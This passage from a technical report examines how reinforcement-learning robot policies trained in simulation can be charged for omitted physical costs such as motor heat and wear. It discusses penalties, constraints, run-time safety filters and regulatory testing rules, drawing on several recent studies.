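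The manual also separates systematic error from random error, the only kind that more samples reduce. A missing cost is a systematic error, so running more simulated fights doesn't reveal it. Where no live data exist, the manual allows other evidence, such as expert review or comparison with a more detailed model, but warns that the lack of live data may prevent approval.

A companion manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), requires test plans to state when and how often developers retrain a model, including during tests. This would help outsiders decide which flights belong to which policy. But the manual explicitly excludes reinforcement learning, the method used to train the dogfighting agents, until test procedures for it mature. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation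 of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers non-binding advice on testing autonomous systems earlier in development.

For road vehicles, the main change is a new UN regulation on automated driving. A UN forum voted for it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It isn't law yet. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

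Manufacturers must show that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). According to the official session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring once vehicles are on the road. A parallel set of global rules, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), combines virtual, track and real-world testing with monitoring after deployment, much like the stages above.

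Two existing regulations, both on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, take a similar approach. A UN regulation on driver assistance includes an annex on judging the credibility of virtual tools. An EU regulation on fully automated vehicles sets criteria for assessing virtual test results and specifies what data manufacturers must report from vehicles in use.

The session notes don't mention a duty to list the costs a simulator omits. Much may depend on how authorities interpret "credibility". Draft guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs would let assessors run some confirmatory tests virtually, but those tests would be expected to stay within the scope and capability of the tools. An assessor could use that condition to reject a virtual test of pedestrian safety in a simulator with unrealistic pedestrians. Before rejecting a test because the simulator omits tyre wear or passenger discomfort, an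 assessor would have to decide that the cost belongs in the safety case.

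## Does charging for the cost in training solve the problem?

Penalizing motor heat during training largely solves the problem for heat. Robots trained with this penalty have walked until their batteries ran out, on tasks where ordinary policies caused overheating. But the designer must be able to calculate the cost, and too large a penalty can leave a robot standing still. Training a policy to cope with hot motors or worn gears is a different approach and may leave the damage unchanged.

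### Prices, budgets and limits

The simplest remedy is a penalty. At every step, the designer subtracts the cost from the reward at a fixed price λ:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ c(s, a)

A penalty fixes the price and lets training decide how much of the cost to incur. A constraint fixes the amount and lets training find the price. The designer sets a budget b for the total cost C(π), and training works with an expression called the Lagrangian:

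L(π, λ) = J_sim(π) − λ (C(π) − b), with λ ≥ 0

Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price, or multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + β (C(π) − b))

Here β sets the size of each update. The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under budget.

The three invented policies A, B and C cost 30, 10 and 2 units. With a budget of 10 and a price of zero, training selects A, which is 20 units over budget. With β = 0.001, the price then rises by 0.02 per update. After 11 updates it reaches 0.22, which is above the break-even price of 0.2, so training switches to B. B costs exactly 10 units, so the price stops changing. With a budget of 5, none of the three would match the budget exactly, and training would keep switching between B and C at a price near 0.75.

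In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on BRUCE, a humanoid robot 70 cm tall. They first tried nine fixed penalty weights on the energy its motors used. Low weights saved little energy, and high weights made the robot fall often. They then tested energy limits from 20 to 100 joules per 24-second episode and chose 60, which best balanced saving energy and staying upright. On the real robot, the motors drew 1.75 watts with the constrained policy, 3.91 with the penalised policy, and 9.12 with a conventional controller that plans each step from a model of the robot.

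In theory, a fixed penalty equal to the multiplier's final value should favour the same policy. The constraint therefore probably helps because it sets that value automatically, and perhaps also because of its timing. The multiplier started at zero, so the robot could begin learning to walk before energy use was heavily penalised.

Constraints are also easier to discuss with a mechanic, because a budget has a physical unit. But they become harder to satisfy together as more are added. When Huang and colleagues raised the number of constraints from two to five, the simulated robot stayed up for less time, and training never brought the robot's collisions with itself within the limit. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes the same instability and an alternative method, which ends training episodes at random when the policy breaks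 a limit, so that the policy loses the reward it would have earned later.

A run-time limit works on the policy's commands while the machine is running. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a typical rule. If h is the distance to an obstacle and α is a positive constant, a command must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α h

With α = 0.5 per second, a robot 2 m from a wall may approach it at up to 1 m/s, and a robot 0.5 m away at up to 0.25 m/s. The software leaves commands that obey the rule unchanged and replaces any other command with the nearest one that obeys it. Qian and colleagues applied the same formula to motor temperature, but used it to calculate a penalty in training rather than to replace commands.

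### Charging for the temperature a gait is heading for

The most detailed test of a heat penalty is the November 2026 study by Ségas and colleagues. Motor temperatures barely change within a training episode, so the team penalized the policy for the temperatures its current gait would eventually produce. They fitted a thermal model to two four-hour runs of one Unitree Go2. The model's average error was below 1 °C on 21 other recordings, some from a second robot.

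During training, the model takes each joint's recent torque and speed, averaged over about a second, and calculates where the 12 motors would settle if the robot kept walking that way. The penalty is proportional to

P = ( (1/12) Σⱼ xⱼ²⁰ )^(1/20)

where xⱼ is 0 for a motor that would settle at 40 °C or below and 1 for one that would settle at 80 °C. The high power makes the hottest motor count most. If one motor has x = 1 and the other eleven have 0.5, P is about 0.88. Spreading the same total evenly would lower it to 0.54.

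The study compared this policy with an ordinary one and one with an extra penalty on squared torque. The torque penalty had the highest weight at which policies still learned to walk on every training terrain. The Go2 shuts down at about 86 °C.

| Policy | Hottest motor in simulation, 5 kg load | Real robot, 5 kg load | Real factory circuit, no load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Would settle at 131 °C | Overheated after 19 minutes | Overheated after 111 minutes |
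| Strongest squared-torque penalty | Would settle at 80 °C | Not tested | Not tested |
| Penalty on modelled heat | Would settle at 72 °C | Battery empty after 174 minutes, hottest motor 72 °C | Battery empty after 193 minutes, hottest motor 64 °C |

The factory circuit included a steep staircase and a ramp, so the longer run wasn't limited to easy ground. With the 5 kg load, the heat-penalised policy drew 142 watts, compared with 244 for the ordinary one.

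The squared-torque policy in the middle row was not tested on the real robot. In simulation, it settled 6 °C below the shutdown temperature even with air at 30 °C, so on the real robot it might also have walked until the battery ran out. The hardware results therefore show that penalizing heat works, but not that doing so requires a thermal model. The thermal model's advantage over the squared-torque penalty is 8 °C in simulation.

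The heat penalty reduced performance modestly. On simulated stairs, the robot's speed error rose by 18–19%, or about 0.02–0.03 m/s at a commanded 0.8 m/s. On uphill slopes, the robot ended up closer to its target than under the ordinary policy. It did not fall in at least 99.7% of the runs on difficult terrain.

### What caution can cost

In May 2026, Wan and colleagues found a much larger drawback with a different penalty and an older robot, the Unitree A1. They compared a normal policy (their original walking policy), a residual policy (the same policy with corrections from a second network) and a conservative policy. The conservative policy was a single network that learned to walk on difficult terrain, then trained further on nearly flat ground with a temperature penalty. The residual policy's second network lost reward for large corrections, and its heat penalty stayed close to zero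 until a motor reached about 50 °C.

| Test, with a 3 kg load | Normal | Conservative | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real 650 m outdoor route | Overheated after about 5 minutes | Fell going down stairs | Finished in about 13 minutes |
| Simulated stairs, motors start at 30 °C | Over 99% succeeded | Fell or got stuck | Almost the same as normal |
| Simulated stairs, motors start at 58 °C | About 70% overheated | Fell or got stuck | Under 10% overheated, but about 70% drifted off course |

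The conservative policy also responded slowly to changes in commanded speed, even with cool motors. But caution alone doesn't explain its failure on stairs. Its heat training took place on almost flat ground, so it may have lost the ability to climb.

The residual policy preserved performance while the motors were cool. When they were hot, it limited further heating partly by letting the robot turn away from its planned path. That may be acceptable in a field, but on an open staircase it could be worse than stopping.

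This approach suits heat because a motor recovers when it cools. Gears don't recover from wear, so a policy that walked hard until they were nearly worn out and then became gentle would prevent very little wear. For wear and fatigue, the penalty has to apply from the first step.

### Tolerance is not restraint

A policy is tolerant if it keeps working when the robot's motors are hot or its gears are worn, and restrained if it causes less of that heat or wear. Domain randomisation can teach tolerance without restraint, because a policy trained on many weakened robots learns to succeed with a weak robot, but the training doesn't penalise it for weakening the robot.

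Inami, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid*, trained their robot both to reduce motor heat and to tolerate it. The robot, a Unitree G1, ran the 100 m, 400 m and 1500 m at a robot competition in Beijing. In early trials, its motors had overheated after about 50 m, and it fell. To build tolerance, the team made the simulated motors lose a random 17% to 39% of their torque when fully heated, without letting the policy observe the loss. They write that this randomisation "targets robustness, not heat reduction".

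To restrain the policy, the team penalised squared torque in the joint that ran hottest, the one that swings the thigh. They also penalised the knees, the ankles and another hip joint, because a policy that spares a single joint can shift the load to others. The robot finished three of its four races. But the team had also fitted heat-dissipating plates and a temperature-based speed limiter, and they didn't test the changes separately, so we can't tell from the races how much the penalty contributed.

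Inami and colleagues' randomisation may have encouraged a little restraint, because the simulated loss of torque grew with the policy's own effort. A policy that pushed hard early in an episode had weaker motors later. When a developer says that training "included" heat or wear, it is useful to check whether the policy's effort weakened its motors later in the simulation.

*Taming VLAs Under Robot Execution Errors* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboStress, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. Its seven scenarios represent heavy loads, temperature changes and worn joints by increasing friction, slack in the gears, flexing and errors in gravity compensation. The severity is fixed or rises on a preset schedule, regardless of how gently the arm moves. The benchmark scores only success at the task, so it measures how well a policy tolerates wear but not how much wear the policy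 causes.

Even tolerance was hard to achieve. Across the seven scenarios, two ordinary policies succeeded 49.1% and 41.7% of the time. Adding random noise to the gripper commands during training changed those rates to 51.0% and 39.8%, though this didn't test training on worn joints. Correcting the policy during use, based on the difference between commanded and actual movement, worked better, at 56.6% and 44.2%. Part of that gain might come from pushing harder against friction, which could wear a real joint faster, but the benchmark would measure only the higher success rate.

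### The case against too much realism

Morgenstein argues that realistic constraints can prevent a policy from learning at all, and that the problem is worse for larger robots. If a humanoid becomes c times larger in every dimension, the joint stiffness it needs to hold itself up grows roughly as c⁴, while the torque its motors can deliver grows only as c³. Training explores by trying random movements. In a large, stiff robot, these quickly hit the torque limits, so the policy learns little from them.

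Morgenstein's solution is to train one policy in an idealised simulator with no joint friction, no delays and no limits on torque or speed. A second policy then learns to imitate its motion in an accurate simulator, and this second policy runs on the robot. Apptronik used this method on its Apollo humanoid. The paper shows that the method can work, but not that it works better than training in the accurate simulator from the start, because it doesn't compare the two.

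The argument is about physical limits, but it extends to costs. An untrained robot moves clumsily and wastes most of its effort, so a heavy penalty on effort can make standing still the best option it finds. But imitation can preserve an inefficient gait. Ségas and colleagues' ordinary policy walked in a crouch, while their cooler one stood upright. If the first policy learns a hot, crouched gait in a simulator without heat, a second policy rewarded for copying its joint positions will tend to crouch too.

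### Adding the cost late

One compromise is to let the policy learn the task first and add the cost afterwards. Ségas and colleagues trained for up to 15,000 rounds and switched on the full heat penalty after the first 5,000, when the policy could already handle the terrain. The policy then changed its posture and could still climb.

Wan and colleagues also added their penalty late, but on difficult terrain their single policy ended up standing still. The studies differ in the robot, the size of the penalty and what it penalizes, so they don't show why one succeeded. One plausible reason is that Ségas and colleagues penalized the temperature a gait would eventually reach, which responds to a better gait within a second or so. Wan and colleagues penalized the rate of heating, which also depends on how hot the motors were when the episode began.

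Adding the penalty late in training is therefore reasonable but unproven, because none of these studies compared introducing the same penalty early and late for the same policy. A developer who adds a penalty late should also keep training long enough for the old behavior to disappear, and check that it has.

### A wrong price

Ségas and colleagues tried three penalty weights for modelled heat. At the lowest weight, the motors ran hotter than under the policy trained with the simple torque penalty. With a 5 kg load, the hottest motor settled 5 °C cooler at the highest weight than at the middle one, but the highest weight also made the robot follow speed commands less accurately on stairs, rough ground and downhill slopes. They chose the middle weight because it gave a good balance. This is sensible engineering, but it gives little indication of what a motor is worth to its owner.

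The right penalty also depends on the job. Inami and colleagues penalized thigh torque five times as heavily for their endurance policy as for their sprint policy, and reduced the sprint penalty further at top speed. A robot can tolerate getting hot during a 24-second race. If its owner later used the sprint policy for an hour of deliveries, the penalty used in training would have been too low, even though nothing in the simulator had changed.

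### A proxy that misses the cost

Ségas and colleagues' ordinary policy overheated in 19 minutes even though its reward already penalised two quantities related to heat, the mechanical power of the joints and an uneven distribution of that power. Increasing either penalty worked less well than penalising squared torque.

Mechanical power is torque multiplied by speed, so it excludes the heat a motor produces while holding a load still. Huang and colleagues' energy budget excludes this heat too. Their constrained policy needed less knee torque, so it probably heated the knees less, but they didn't report temperatures. Penalising uneven heating has a different flaw, because a policy can reduce the penalty by heating the cool motors until they match the hot ones.

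A better model leaves fewer gaps but can create new ones. In the Go2 model, walking faster cools the motors more because air flows past the robot faster. A policy could therefore have reduced its heat penalty by walking faster than commanded. Ségas and colleagues prevented this by calculating the cooling from the commanded speed.

### A limit that hides the habit

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of removing a policy's run-time limit. In 1,000 random simulated layouts, a simple robot had to reach a goal without hitting anything.

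| Protection during training | Success with the filter on | Success with no filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | 51.4% |
| Penalty | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The two policies trained with the filter looked equally safe while it was on. With the filter off, the one trained without a penalty did worse than a policy trained with no protection. The filter had corrected its dangerous commands, so training did little to discourage them. Nearly all the improvement that remained without the filter came from the penalty.

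A penalty doesn't always prevent this dependence. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents on a pendulum and on simulated spacecraft docking. In one two-dimensional docking test, agents trained with a limiter docked 92% of the time with it and 34% without it. Adding a penalty for triggering the limiter changed those figures to 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty did as well without the limiter as with it. Among agents trained identically except for the random seed, only some became dependent.

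*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) points out that the policy's behaviour without the limiter may not matter if the limiter always stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a filter does not reduce final performance if the filter prevents every violation and otherwise interferes as little as possible. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) adds that a policy trained and deployed with the same filter can learn to avoid unnecessary overrides.

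The reply works for a cost that begins at a threshold, such as a collision, but poorly for costs that build up below one, such as metal fatigue. Developers can also change how a policy behaves before it reaches the limit, as Shield AI did when it added a rule on closing speed to its agent's training.

### Tests each remedy still needs

After adding a penalty, the developer should train policies at several penalty weights, with several random seeds, and report both task performance and the physical cost at each weight. The hardware comparison should include the policy trained with the best simple penalty as well as the ordinary policy. For the Go2, that means running the policy trained with the squared-torque penalty while the robot carries a 5 kg load, until the robot overheats or its battery runs out.

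The developer should check a constraint with an instrument that was not used in training. Huang and colleagues' real runs lasted ten seconds each, too short for the motors to heat up fully, so a half-hour walk with temperature sensors would be a useful further test. Because the constraint limits an average, the developer should also report the runs with the highest values of the constrained quantity, and repeat the test with loads and terrain outside the training range.

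A good way to test a run-time limit is Hamilton and colleagues' procedure of training with ten random seeds and evaluating each agent 100 times, with the limiter on and off. The tests without the limiter belong in simulation. On the real machine, the developer can record how often the limiter acts and how much it changes each command. Inami and colleagues reported that their limiter engaged in the 100 m race after 22.1 seconds and stayed inactive in the logged 400 m and 1500 m races, so readers can see which results depended on it.

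Evaluating tolerance training requires measuring the damage directly, starting with a cool robot in good condition. If the tolerant policy heats the motors as fast as the ordinary one, it has only learned to keep working despite the heat.

All of these tests should include costs that the developer did not charge for, such as gear wear when the policy was trained to keep the robot's motors cool.
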